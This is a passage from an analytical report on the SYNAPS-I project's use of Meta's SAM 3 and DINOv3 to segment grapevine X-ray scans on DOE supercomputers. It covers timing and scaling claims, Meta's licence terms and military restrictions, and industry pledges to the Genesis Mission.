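The stage times leave out several things a scientist at the beamline would have to wait for. In their scaling tests at NERSC, Chong and colleagues excluded queue time, the delay in submitting a job and Prefect's own overhead for every stage except the last, and they presumably did the same for the stage times above. The scan itself adds about three minutes. Copying the new file to the beamline's data server and recording its details took a median of 56 seconds in the 2025 system. With nine minutes of computing, the total is about 13 minutes. That would leave two of Meta's 15 minutes for queues and sending the results back, or seven of the 20 minutes in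 the study's title. If Meta counted from the end of the scan, it allowed about five minutes for these steps.

This is a reconstruction, but it needs no unlikely assumptions, and nothing in the timings contradicts Meta's figure.

Queue times are the least predictable part. For the 2025 system, NERSC gave the beamline's jobs priority, and Argonne used a special queue for urgent work and kept nodes open between jobs so the next could start immediately. But the NERSC jobs needed only one CPU node for reconstruction. Getting 40 GPU nodes at short notice is much harder, and reserving them in advance could leave them idle whenever the scientist stops to change a sample.

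Abramov and colleagues also describe a failure in ordinary use. A burst of requests to delete old files ran into a permissions error, leaving jobs hanging until they filled the queue. Their medians cover only successful runs.

The editorial's main text makes a much bolder claim, that early versions of SYNAPS-I turn "petabytes of imaging data" into knowledge in under 15 minutes. This can't describe a single run, because the largest grapevine file was 15 gigabytes and a petabyte would hold more than 66,000 files that size.

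### Keeping up with the experiment

Meta wrote that the software lets scientists study biological processes "at the speed of data acquisition itself". Whether the software can keep up with the scans depends on how often they arrive.

Going by the times in TomoBank's file names, the longest gap between grapevine scans was 11.5 minutes, and the others were between 4.5 and about 7.5. With a 15-minute turnaround, the first labelled volume would arrive around the start of the fourth scan. The scientist could still change the rest of the 38-minute sequence, but could not use each result to plan the next scan.

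The software also has to keep up with the scans. In the second sequence, the scans were 5.5 minutes apart on average, but SAM 3 needed 7.2 minutes for each at NERSC. With one set of nodes, each scan would wait 1.7 minutes longer than the one before it, and processing of the eighth would start about 12 minutes late. A second set of nodes at NERSC would solve this. Sending alternate scans to NERSC and Argonne would too, since each site would then get a new one only every 11 minutes.

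### Looking for the 300 chips

Meta said the team deployed the two models across 300 A100 chips, but the timed runs used far fewer. At NERSC, they used 160 chips, with 32 nodes for SAM 3 and eight for DINOv3-Seg. At Argonne, they used 32 chips on eight GPU nodes, bringing the total for both sites to 192. The largest SAM 3 test used 184 chips on 46 nodes.

There seems to be no published source for the figure of 300 chips in Meta's post. It may refer to two full sets of nodes at NERSC, working on overlapping scans to keep up with the scanning. Together they would have 320 chips, which someone might round to 300. Meta could also have been counting a reservation, or a demonstration that the team did not include in its timings. But the figure does not mean that one scan needs 300 chips to finish in 15 minutes, because Argonne did the computing in about nine minutes with roughly a tenth as many.

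### Why more machines stop helping

Chong and colleagues tested how the run time changes with the number of nodes, using one grapevine scan of 9.36 gigabytes at NERSC. These are the results for SAM 3, with the speed-up and chip-hours worked out from their mean times:

| Nodes | Chips | Mean seconds | Speed-up over one node | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3,530 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,173 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
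| 8 | 32 | 673 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 534 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 96 | 418 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 32 | 128 | 357 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| 40 | 160 | 404 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| 46 | 184 | 414 | 8.5 | 21.1 |

Going from one node to 32 cut the time from nearly an hour (3,530 seconds) to about six minutes (357 seconds), which is 9.9 times faster with 32 times as many machines. Total chip time more than tripled, from 3.9 chip-hours on 4 chips to 12.7 chip-hours on 128.

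Labelling slices is easy to divide up, because each chip can work on its own slices without waiting for the others. But some of the time does not shrink when more machines join in. Each chip has to load the model before it can label anything, for instance, and that takes as long on 128 chips as on four. A simple formula for the run time on *N* nodes is

*T*(*N*) = *a* + *b* / *N*

where *a* is the fixed time and *b* is the work that the nodes can share, both in seconds. The results for one node and 32 nodes give *a* ≈ 255 and *b* ≈ 3,275. The formula then predicts 664 seconds for eight nodes, very close to the measured 673, and 391 seconds for 24 nodes, against 418.

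So more than four of the six minutes on 32 nodes appear to be fixed time. No number of nodes could make the job more than about 14 times faster than it is on one node (3,530 / 255 = 13.8). This estimate is rough because the team ran the one-node test only once.

Beyond 32 nodes, the measured times are slightly longer than the formula predicts. Extra nodes can cause delays, for example when they all read from the same storage at once. The improvement seems to have stopped at about 32 nodes, but the results varied too much between runs to conclude that 40 nodes are slower.

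The other stages stop benefiting from more nodes sooner. Reconstruction time fell from 110 seconds on one node to 21 on eight, with little gain after that. DINOv3-Seg took 275 seconds on one node and 188 on eight, so most of its time seems to be fixed. Combining the results took 83 to 88 seconds regardless of the number of nodes.

These figures suggest that the team could have used fewer chips at NERSC. On this scan, DINOv3-Seg on a single node would usually have finished before SAM 3 did on 32, so its other seven nodes would rarely have made the final result available sooner, although the one-node times varied a lot.

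SAM 3 was also much slower here than in Meta's own test, where it took 30 milliseconds to process an image on an H200. If the scan had about 2,000 slices, the one-node run took about seven seconds of chip time per slice, more than 200 times as long. The A100 is an older chip, but that cannot explain most of the gap. The slices are larger than the images SAM 3 takes as input, so the team may have cut each one into pieces and run the model on every piece. Saving a separate mask for every vessel also takes time.

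### A month of expert annotation

Meta and the *IUCrJ* editorial both mention a month, but neither gives a source for the figure or specifies who did the work, how many hours it took or how many slices it covered. The public dataset has only 42 labelled cross-sections across 14 scans, so there is no sign that anyone labelled a complete grapevine scan by hand for this project. The month is probably an estimate. The main text of *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* also gives a different baseline from its caption. It describes a task that "previously took days".

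A month of work is about 160 hours, or less than five minutes for each of 2,000 slices. That seems too fast for someone outlining every vessel and marking eight classes. An expert would more likely label some slices and let software fill in the ones between.

*Digitally deconstructing leaves in 3D using X‐ray microcomputed tomography and machine learning* (Théroux‐Rancourt, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) puts a coarse hand segmentation of a leaf scan at up to a day and a detailed one at hundreds of hours. A month is therefore a reasonable figure for carefully labelling a whole scan by hand.

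It poorly describes the limits plant scientists faced in 2026, because a program called TANAX was already measuring the vessels in micro-CT scans of grapevine stems by 2011. According to an abstract on Berkeley Lab's *Plant Vasculature* page, TANAX found every connection among 115 vessels in a 4.5-millimetre piece of stem. It produced results similar to a manual analysis in a fraction of the time.

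Théroux‐Rancourt and colleagues reduced the manual labelling to six slices per scan. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees to classify each pixel. The trees use features such as brightness, nearby edges and the size of the surrounding structure. On a scan of a Cabernet Sauvignon leaf, the program could label the remaining slices, usually more than 1,500, in a few hours. But a researcher had to label six new slices and retrain the program for every scan.

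Two years later, Rippner, Raja and colleagues (2022) removed that step with a neural network, described in *A workflow for segmenting soil and plant X-ray CT images*. They trained it on walnut leaves scanned at beamline 8.3.2. Five labelled slices from each of at least three leaves were enough for it to label a new leaf. It took less than 0.02 seconds per image, so 2,000 slices would take about 40 seconds. They ran it on Google's Colaboratory, where users can get a suitable GPU free or for about $10 a month.

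McElrone, the plant scientist in the SYNAPS-I study, co-authored all three earlier papers. His colleagues therefore had ways to avoid a month of manual work, including one that took minutes, long before they used Meta's models.

The older methods did somewhat different jobs. The two leaf programs classified tissues but did not outline individual vessels or separate full ones from dry ones. Both were least accurate on veins, the part of a leaf that contains the xylem. The 2022 network had an F1 score of about 60% on veins, compared with more than 80% on the outer skin and the main leaf tissue, so it might also have done badly on the vessels of a leaf stalk. TANAX measured individual vessels, but its purpose was to map how they connect.

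Researchers had also run the whole analysis on a supercomputer before. *Toward real-time analysis of synchrotron micro-tomography data* (2021) describes a trial in which Oak Ridge's Summit machine reconstructed micro-CT data, removed noise with neural networks and segmented the result.

SYNAPS-I's advance is to join these pieces together, so the scientist gets individual vessels, each marked as full or dry, without moving files or starting programs by hand. This is useful for a research team, but a much smaller advance than going from a month to 15 minutes. To measure the advance, the team would have to train a network like the 2022 one on the same grapevine labels and compare both the time and the results.

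### The work that comes first

The 15 minutes excludes the expert labelling and the fine-tuning, and Chong and colleagues do not report in their supplement how long either took.

Labelling the 42 cross-sections would take roughly a working week at one hour each, or 168 hours at four hours each. The higher figure is about the same as the month that the software is supposed to save on a single scan, so the software may save no time on the first scan of a new kind of sample.

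The labelling averages three slices per scan across the 14 public scans, half of what the 2020 method needed. If the models also work on other grapevines, the labelling per scan soon becomes trivial, but the saving over the 2020 method is modest if every new plant needs its own labels.

The general model in *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* needs no such preparation. A team could use it on the first day of an experiment, then label its own slices once it knew the scans were good enough to justify the work.

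### Moving to a shared system

Since the spring of 2026, the project has been moving parts of this process to the American Science and Security Cloud, the Genesis Mission's shared computing service, which Oak Ridge coordinates. The team demonstrated it in May at the AI+ Expo. Dylan McReynolds, who leads the data platforms programme in the ALS's computing group, explained the change in an interview with Lee.

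The team's earlier software relied on an outside company to transfer files. McReynolds did not name it, but the published versions all used Globus. The cloud now has its own transfer service, and the team has also begun using its job scheduler to start reconstructions. A shared model store and data catalogue should let one facility find and reuse what another has made. McReynolds acknowledged that the team could do all of this before, but said shared tools are easier to maintain and pass on.

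The service most likely to save time is "Inference as a Service", which the team was looking forward to using. Inference means running a trained model on new data. The software currently reloads SAM 3 and DINOv3-Seg for every new dataset, but the new service would keep them loaded on DOE's machines between scans. If loading accounts for most of SAM 3's four minutes of fixed time, the six-minute run on 32 nodes could drop to about two minutes. This is only an upper estimate of the gain, as the team has not published timings for the new service.

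The SYNAPS-I facilities together have 17 tomography beamlines, and McReynolds expects the cloud to improve data processing for hundreds of experiments a year. The beamlines could all share the transfer and scheduling tools fairly easily, but the models would be harder to share because each new material would probably need its own labels.

Chips could also run short. If all 17 beamlines processed a scan at the same time, they would need 2,720 A100s with the node counts from the NERSC runs, or 544 with the Argonne counts. Abramov and colleagues foresaw a similar problem as more beamlines start streaming their data to supercomputers. They suggested reserving computing time for each beamline, and described deciding how to divide that time as a matter of economic policy more than scheduling.

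## Running Meta's models on government computers

The SYNAPS-I team labelled its grapevine scans on DOE supercomputers, using copies of SAM 3 and DINOv3 that it had downloaded and modified. Meta argues that laboratories need models they can download, fine-tune and run on government infrastructure, because they keep their unpublished data and AI models there. The argument is strong on fine-tuning but weaker on secrecy, because OpenAI has installed a closed model inside a nuclear weapons laboratory.

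The laboratories are also less strict about outside computers than Meta's post suggests. In 2022, Rippner and colleagues used Google's Colaboratory to segment scans of leaves taken at the same beamline as the grapevine scans. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, many of which presumably run on outside servers. Keeping data inside the laboratories matters more for scans of a company's unreleased battery or a weapon part than for the grapevine scans, which the team later made public.

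### What a laboratory can do with the weights

With an online service, a laboratory sends its images to a company's computers and gets back a result. With downloaded weights, it does the whole job itself, in roughly these steps:

1. Staff accept the licence, give Meta their contact details and download the files. They can then copy the model to a machine with no internet connection.
2. They fine-tune it on their own labelled images. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model online, but the customer has to upload the training images, and the company usually keeps the adapted model on its servers.
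3. They attach new parts. DINOv3-Seg works from DINOv3's patch vectors, which a service that returned only finished outlines would not provide.
4. They run the model close to the data, on as many chips as they can get, and pay the developer nothing per image. The scans are large, so sending every one to a company could also be slow.
5. They keep the version they tested. A company can change or withdraw an online model halfway through a drought study, and the researchers might then mistake a change in the software for a change in the vines.

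In return, the laboratory takes on work that a company would otherwise do. Storing the models is easy. SAM 3's 850 million parameters need about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single graphics processor. But a scan has so many slices that labelling the whole scan quickly takes many processors. The laboratory also needs people to write the software that moves the data and schedules the jobs, and to fix it when jobs hang.

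The laboratory is also responsible for security. Some common formats for model files can run hidden code when a program opens them, so staff should check where a file came from. One way is to compare hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is altered. *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), a copy of the weights that the company Cubert posted in September, includes the original hashes and a program for checking them. A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the original, but the original could still be unsafe.

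Testing may be the largest task. Meta supplies both models "as is" and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether they suit a purpose. If SAM 3 misses half the vessels in a new species of plant, Meta has no obligation to find or fix the problem. A paid online service would not necessarily offer more protection, since few companies guarantee accuracy on a customer's own images.

### What the licences allow and require

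Meta's *SAM License* (2025) and *DINOv3 License* (2025) are nearly identical. Anyone who accepts them may use, copy, modify and distribute the models free of charge. The DINOv3 licence permits commercial use, as The Decoder noted when Meta released the model with its training code.

Anyone who passes on a model, altered or not, must do so on Meta's terms and include a copy of the licence. For DINOv3, they must also display "Built with DINOv3" prominently, for example on a website or in the documentation. Researchers who publish results from either model must acknowledge that they used it, as most scientists would anyway.

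Meta gives no warranty and excludes liability for damages of every kind. If someone sues Meta over a laboratory's use of a model, the laboratory has to cover the cost. Federal agencies generally cannot make such an open-ended promise, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. The problem may not arise here, since contractors run all five SYNAPS-I laboratories for DOE. At Berkeley Lab, the licensee is probably the University of California.

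The licences have no end date. Meta can terminate either licence if the user breaches any of its terms, and neither gives the user time to fix the breach first. The user must then stop using the model and delete it. A licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes the user's intellectual property.

Meta can also change the terms at any time, provided the new ones are "similar in spirit" to the old. Changes take effect immediately, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts them. This is awkward for a project that will run for years, because its lawyers can approve only the current terms.

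The DINOv3 licence appears to contain a drafting error. Meta lists section 9 among the sections that stay in force after termination, but the licence has only eight. The list also omits the limits on Meta's liability, which Meta included in the equivalent list for SAM 3 three months later.

### Who owns the fine-tuned versions

Under both licences, a laboratory owns the modifications it makes, and Meta owns the original model. But a fine-tuned model still contains most of what Meta built, so the laboratory can share it only under Meta's licence. Berkeley Lab, for example, could not release the whole of DINOv3-Seg under a standard open-source licence.

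Argonne had more freedom with tomo-center, its program for finding a scan's rotation axis. The program's fine-tuned model builds on DINOv2, which Meta released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with few conditions. Tang and colleagues released the code under the permissive BSD-3 licence, and Argonne lets anyone download the model.

The SYNAPS-I laboratories do not appear to have published terms for their versions of SAM 3 and DINOv3, or said which of the five laboratories owns them. They could try to avoid Meta's conditions by publishing only the module they added to DINOv3 and letting users get the rest from Meta. But according to Meta, the team also fine-tuned DINOv3 itself, which would complicate this approach.

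The same issue affects the foundation model that SYNAPS-I plans to train. If the team starts from DINOv3's weights, Meta's terms will apply to the result and to every later version that other laboratories make from it. Training from scratch would let DOE and its contractors choose their own terms, but it would probably take much more computing.

### Military and nuclear work

Meta's most important restrictions for DOE are on how people use the models. Users agree not to use them for activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military equipment and related technical information. They also agree to avoid end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes, nuclear industries or applications", and not to use the models for espionage or to develop guns.

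It is unclear how much nuclear work this covers. On a narrow reading, the list gives examples of uses that trade controls already prohibit. An American laboratory studying reactor fuel for a domestic power plant normally breaks no such control, so it could use SAM 3. On a broad reading, Meta prohibits all use in the nuclear industry. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but a cautious laboratory lawyer might advise against relying on it, since Meta can terminate the licence for any breach.

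The grapevine study is allowed on either reading, but the broad reading would restrict much of the Genesis Mission. The largest of the July awards concerns nuclear facilities. Berkeley Lab's map-digitising project would be a natural use for Meta's models, but it is meant to help find sites for nuclear waste. On the broad reading, neither project could use SAM 3 or DINOv3 without Meta's permission.

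DOE also oversees the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, through its National Nuclear Security Administration. Weapons work there looks off limits on both readings, because much of it is military and some probably falls under ITAR. The restriction applies to the activity, not the institution, so Los Alamos could still use SAM 3 to outline tumours in a cancer study. Although finding cracks in a CT scan of a warhead component is technically much the same task as finding vessels in a vine, the laboratory could not use the model for it.

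Users also must not "permit others" to break the restriction. If Berkeley Lab put its fine-tuned models in the shared store of the American Science and Security Cloud, the lab would need a way to keep them out of weapons projects. A beamline that accepts industrial users would also have to be careful, because an aerospace company might bring a part whose design falls under ITAR.

Meta could solve this with a signed exception, which both licences allow for. It did something similar in November 2024, when it opened its Llama language models to US agencies and contractors for national security work, despite a general ban on military uses. There is no public sign of an exception for SAM 3 or DINOv3.

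A weapons laboratory could also use Meta's older vision models. The first Segment Anything model is under Apache 2.0, which has no military or nuclear restriction. Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools, says the license permits use in commercial products and internal systems. Meta's newer vision models are more capable but have stricter terms.

### Whether "open source" is the right term

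The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit organisation, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Under that definition, a licence may not restrict who uses the software or what they use it for. According to the OSI's notes, a licence may remind users that export control laws exist, but may not make obeying them a condition of the licence. Both of Meta's licences include such a condition.

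In October 2024, the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems, since a trained model involves data and weights as well as code. SAM 3 and DINOv3 meet only some of its requirements:

| OSI requirement for open-source AI | SAM 3 and DINOv3 |
|---|---|
| Use for any purpose, without asking permission | No, because of the military and nuclear restrictions |
| Freedom to study how the system works | Partly: the weights are available, but users may not "reverse engineer" the models |
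| Freedom to modify | Yes |
| Freedom to share, with or without changes | Yes, but only on Meta's terms |
| Access to the weights and code | Largely: Meta released DINOv3's training code as well as both models' weights |
| Enough detail about the training data to build a similar system | Partly: Meta describes the data at length, but has not released the Instagram images behind DINOv3 |

The ban on reverse engineering is odd for models that Meta gives to researchers. Taken literally, it could prohibit studying what individual parts of the network do, which is a normal subject of research. Meta probably doesn't intend this, and no laboratory seems to have had trouble over it.

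Meta rejects the OSI's definition of open-source AI. When the OSI published it, a Meta spokesperson replied that there was no single definition, and that earlier ones did not account for the complexity of modern models. This objection is reasonable for training data, because a developer may have no right to publish the images it trained on, and experts disagree about how much of the data others need to study or rebuild a model. The dispute is also older than these two models. According to Fortune (2025), many people argue that Llama does not meet the strict definition either, although Meta has released more of its leading models than most large technology companies.

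But Meta's defence does not justify the restrictions on use, which fail the OSI's original definition for ordinary software. Modern AI's complexity is not a reason for a licence to exclude military work. "Open weights" is therefore the accurate term for SAM 3 and DINOv3. The difference from open source hardly matters for the grapevine team, which could do everything it needed, but it would matter a great deal to a team working on reactor fuel.

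### A closed model at Los Alamos

A laboratory can keep its data in-house without open weights if a company is willing to install a closed model on the laboratory's computers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, with Microsoft's help. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that researchers at Livermore and Sandia would also have access.

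OpenAI's delivery of o3, one of its reasoning models, to Los Alamos was much more elaborate than a download. A company representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights, Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* in April 2026. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. By August 2025, its Venado supercomputer was on a classified network, and scientists could use o3 for nuclear weapons research. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

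The two arrangements give the laboratories different kinds of control:

| | SAM 3 and DINOv3 in SYNAPS-I | o3 on Venado |
|---|---|---|
| How the laboratory gets the model | A download under a standard licence | A delivery under an agreement with OpenAI |
| Where the data stays | On DOE's computers | On a classified DOE network |
| Fine-tuning | The team has done it | Not disclosed |
| Sharing the model | Allowed on Meta's terms | Three laboratories share one installation |
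| Getting a newer version | Another download, if Meta releases one | Another delivery, if OpenAI agrees |
| Nuclear weapons research | Apparently forbidden | One of the main purposes |

OpenAI and Los Alamos have described the installation but not published the full agreement, so it is unclear whether the laboratory can examine the weights, train them further or keep them if the partnership ends. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to limit all three, because a competitor with the weights could run the model without paying, and the armed guards suggest that the company takes this risk seriously.

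Los Alamos has less choice about where it runs the model. When Venado moved to the classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it. A team with open weights could have copied its model to another computer. Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. The partnership seems to have gone well enough to continue, since the lab reported growing use of the models after a year.

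Google has also offered its closed Gemini models on hardware that customers can keep disconnected from the internet, so this arrangement is possible outside Los Alamos. Meta's argument about secrecy therefore establishes only that laboratories need either open weights or a trusted supplier who will install a model on their premises.

The need to alter the model is a better argument for open models. SAM 3 failed on the petiole slices until the SYNAPS-I team fine-tuned it, and DINOv3 could not label tissues until the team added a module. An installed copy of a closed model would have been useless for this work unless the supplier also allowed such changes. Few companies would negotiate a special installation for a beamline study of two leaf stalks, but the team could download Meta's models and start work.

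### Which models Meta releases now

In its July 2026 post, Meta praised openness while its newest language model was closed. The company had built its reputation on the open-weight Llama models, which it launched in February 2023. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the first model in the Muse family, which followed Llama, was proprietary when it came out in April 2026, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

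Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that the model is released under the Apache 2.0 license, so it has none of the military or nuclear restrictions that apply to SAM 3. The Nightly pointed out in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* that users still do not get everything that went into making it.

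The release came with Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay in which Zuckerberg argues for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally do not release the weights of their most advanced models. Meta does much the same with its own best models. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would release the weights.

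On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as SAM 3. Its new licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta also gave the model extra safety training (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). But according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons.

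Meta now decides model by model whether and on what terms to release its AI. It has released a small model on very permissive terms and a large one with conditions, and kept its most capable one closed. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board will also have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. None of this directly affects SAM 3 or DINOv3. Meta also has less reason to hold back these vision models, because they are less commercially sensitive than a leading language model and probably less dangerous. But the company has made no binding promise to release their successors.

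### If Meta stopped releasing vision models

The laboratories' copies of SAM 3 and DINOv3 would keep working, and Meta could not end the licences simply because its strategy had changed. Removing the official download page would not remove the models from circulation, since others can lawfully distribute them, as Cubert's copy of SAM 3 shows. The laboratories would also keep their fine-tuned versions, their own software and the expert labels, which are probably the hardest to replace.

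They would lose future improvements. DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 at segmenting everyday scenes gives a rough idea of how much they might lose by missing one generation. The loss could be smaller on X-ray scans, where much of the performance comes from fine-tuning. Over time, somebody would also have to adapt Meta's code to new chips and fix any security flaws. Meta has no obligation to do this now, but users of a popular model tend to share such fixes, and those users would gradually move to newer models.

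Switching to another developer's model would be inconvenient but manageable. The team would have to attach a new module to the replacement for DINOv3, train that module on the existing labels and test the whole system again. Training should be fairly quick because there are so few labelled cross-sections. Replacing SAM 3 might be harder because the model has to separate vessels that touch. However, the team has already fine-tuned one alternative, Cellpose-SAM. DOE could also use its own open-weight models if they proved suitable.

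A change in the licence would be harder to deal with than an end to new releases. If Meta adopted terms a laboratory could not accept, the laboratory would agree to them by continuing to use SAM 3, even a copy downloaded years earlier. The requirement that new terms be "similar in spirit" gives some protection, but a laboratory that disagreed with Meta about what that means would have to argue its case in a California court.

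## How companies take part in the Genesis Mission, and where Meta fits

The only agreement on public record between Meta and the SYNAPS-I laboratories is the licence that anyone accepts before downloading SAM 3 or DINOv3. Many other technology companies in the Genesis Mission have signed agreements with DOE or made pledges to it. These arrangements range from a statement of intent to a shared supercomputer.

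### What the executive order asks for

The executive order left DOE largely free to choose how to work with companies. The White House text of the order names two possible arrangements. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a laboratory and a company share the work, and the company may contribute money but cannot receive any from the laboratory. A user facility partnership gives a company's researchers time at a facility such as the ALS.

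Every arrangement must protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". The Secretary of Energy also has to:

- write standard partnership, data-use and model-sharing agreements
- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions from the programme, and on trade secrets
- set uniform security rules for outsiders who use federal data, models or computers
- vet those outsiders before they get access

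The ownership policies have to cover inventions "arising from AI-directed experiments". American patent law recognises only people as inventors, so a company and a laboratory could easily disagree about who invented a material that software proposed and a robot made.

The order sets no deadline for these four tasks, but it gave the Department of Energy (DOE) 90 days to list the computing it could use, including companies' machines, and 120 days to plan how to bring in outside datasets, including those of approved companies. In its March 2026 slides, DOE listed a team within ModCon, the consortium behind the early model projects, to introduce companies to laboratory teams and draft intellectual property terms for "lightweight agreements".

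As the Institute for Law & AI points out, the executive order behind the Genesis Mission assigns responsibilities but provides no new funding or legal authority, so the programme depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. DOE therefore had a strong reason to approach companies early.

### The memorandums of December 2025

On 18 December 2025, less than a month after the order, DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which are statements of intent to collaborate. Meta was not among the signatories, which included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, several start-ups and XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions.

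Each signatory had either answered a public request for information or already had a relevant project with DOE or its laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* describes a company of each kind. Amazon Web Services was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory. Radical AI, a New York company whose robotic laboratory feeds the results of its experiments into the next ones, had no project with DOE. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, said the company "went back and forth" to fit the memorandum to its expertise.

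The 24 documents are not all the same, and DOE's announcement did not include their terms. An MOU does not normally oblige either side to deliver or pay for anything. A company and a laboratory that want to do a project together usually need a second, more detailed agreement.

DOE's announcement was most accurate in its opening sentence, which described the signatories only as "interested in collaborating". The headline used the stronger term "collaboration agreements", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of "24 new research partnerships".

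The department's one commercially important commitment was that any products of the work would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should run on different makers' hardware. AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia, which compete to sell AI chips, had all signed.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

In February 2026, DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium, a standing body for its partners. The nonprofit research institute RTI International runs it for DOE through an innovation hub called TechWerx. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the consortium as a single point of access to its members and their resources. The consortium matches members with one another, tells them about funding calls, arranges agreements and tracks the resulting projects.

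Members meet in four working groups, on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. By August DOE had added a fifth, on workforce training. RTI International expects members to work together under "future project agreements", so joining does not by itself commit a company to a project.

A company with an MOU can later join the consortium. Scale AI, which tests AI systems and prepares data for them, signed an MOU in the first half of 2026 and joined the consortium in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*. It offered benchmarks, data preparation, AI agents and support for computer vision and robotics.

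Later that month, DOE announced that members had committed more than $800 million. The consortium then had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, in addition to the 17 national laboratories and five nuclear security sites. DOE said the total covered computing and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. It did not give an amount for any category or name any contributor. It called the sums "reported commitments", which suggests members set the dollar value of their own contributions.

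On 8 October, the White House announced a much larger sum: $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that this included $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (凤凰网, 2026).

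Those five pledges add up to $2 billion, which leaves about $400 million for the other six partners. The $2.4 billion may include the $800 million from July, so adding the two could count some pledges twice.

### What a pledged dollar is worth

In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described federal commitments from more than 15 agencies. The $5 billion is not the same kind of money as the companies' $2.4 billion, so the two figures don't show that companies are contributing about a third of the total.

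Most of the difference comes from credits. A credit lets researchers use a company's service without paying, up to a stated value, and the company usually states that value at its list price. Suppose a company pledges $100 million in credits and lists a processor at $4 an hour. The pledge then covers 25 million hours. These prices are invented, but they show how far the value can move:

- A large customer might negotiate a price of $2.50 an hour, so DOE could have bought the same hours for $62.5 million.
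- If an hour costs the company $1.50 to provide, its own cost is $37.5 million.
- If researchers use only 60% of the credits before they expire, they get 15 million hours, which DOE could have bought for $37.5 million.

The pledge would still appear in the announcement as $100 million.

A guaranteed supply of chips could also be worth more than its list price, because a laboratory may be unable to rent them at any reasonable price when they are scarce. But 凤凰网 noted that cloud companies were already short of computing when they made the October pledges, and that it was unclear how they would reserve any for researchers. A beamline scientist needs processors within minutes of a scan, so credits that only give access to whatever is free that day would be of little use.

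Other contributions are even harder to value, and cash is the only item on DOE's list whose value is obvious. Letting one more laboratory use an existing AI model may cost a company very little, although the same use would be expensive for a paying customer. A company can put almost any hourly rate on its engineers' advice, and some of that advice may also help it sell its products.

The largest pledge, Nvidia's $1 billion, covers five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), so it would average $200 million a year. A competitive award also runs for several months or years, so a fair comparison would need annual figures for both.

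Finally, public money can pay salaries, which cloud credits cannot. SYNAPS-I needed botanists to label grapevine slices, engineers to connect the beamline to the supercomputers, and staff to run the ALS. A useful account of the partnership would list each pledge's type, period and amount used, and what DOE would otherwise have paid for it.

### Jointly built supercomputers

Some companies have gone further and put hardware into the laboratories. DOE's slides list three such machines. Lux is a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice are partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud division.

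Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps critical public notes on the Genesis Mission, puts Lux at about 10,000 AMD processors at Oak Ridge, and Equinox at about 10,000 Nvidia processors at Argonne. Solstice will also be at Argonne. He calls Lux and Equinox "modest", which is fair by the standards of the largest AI companies, but they are very large for a beamline. The timed grapevine runs at NERSC used 160 processors, all of an older type.

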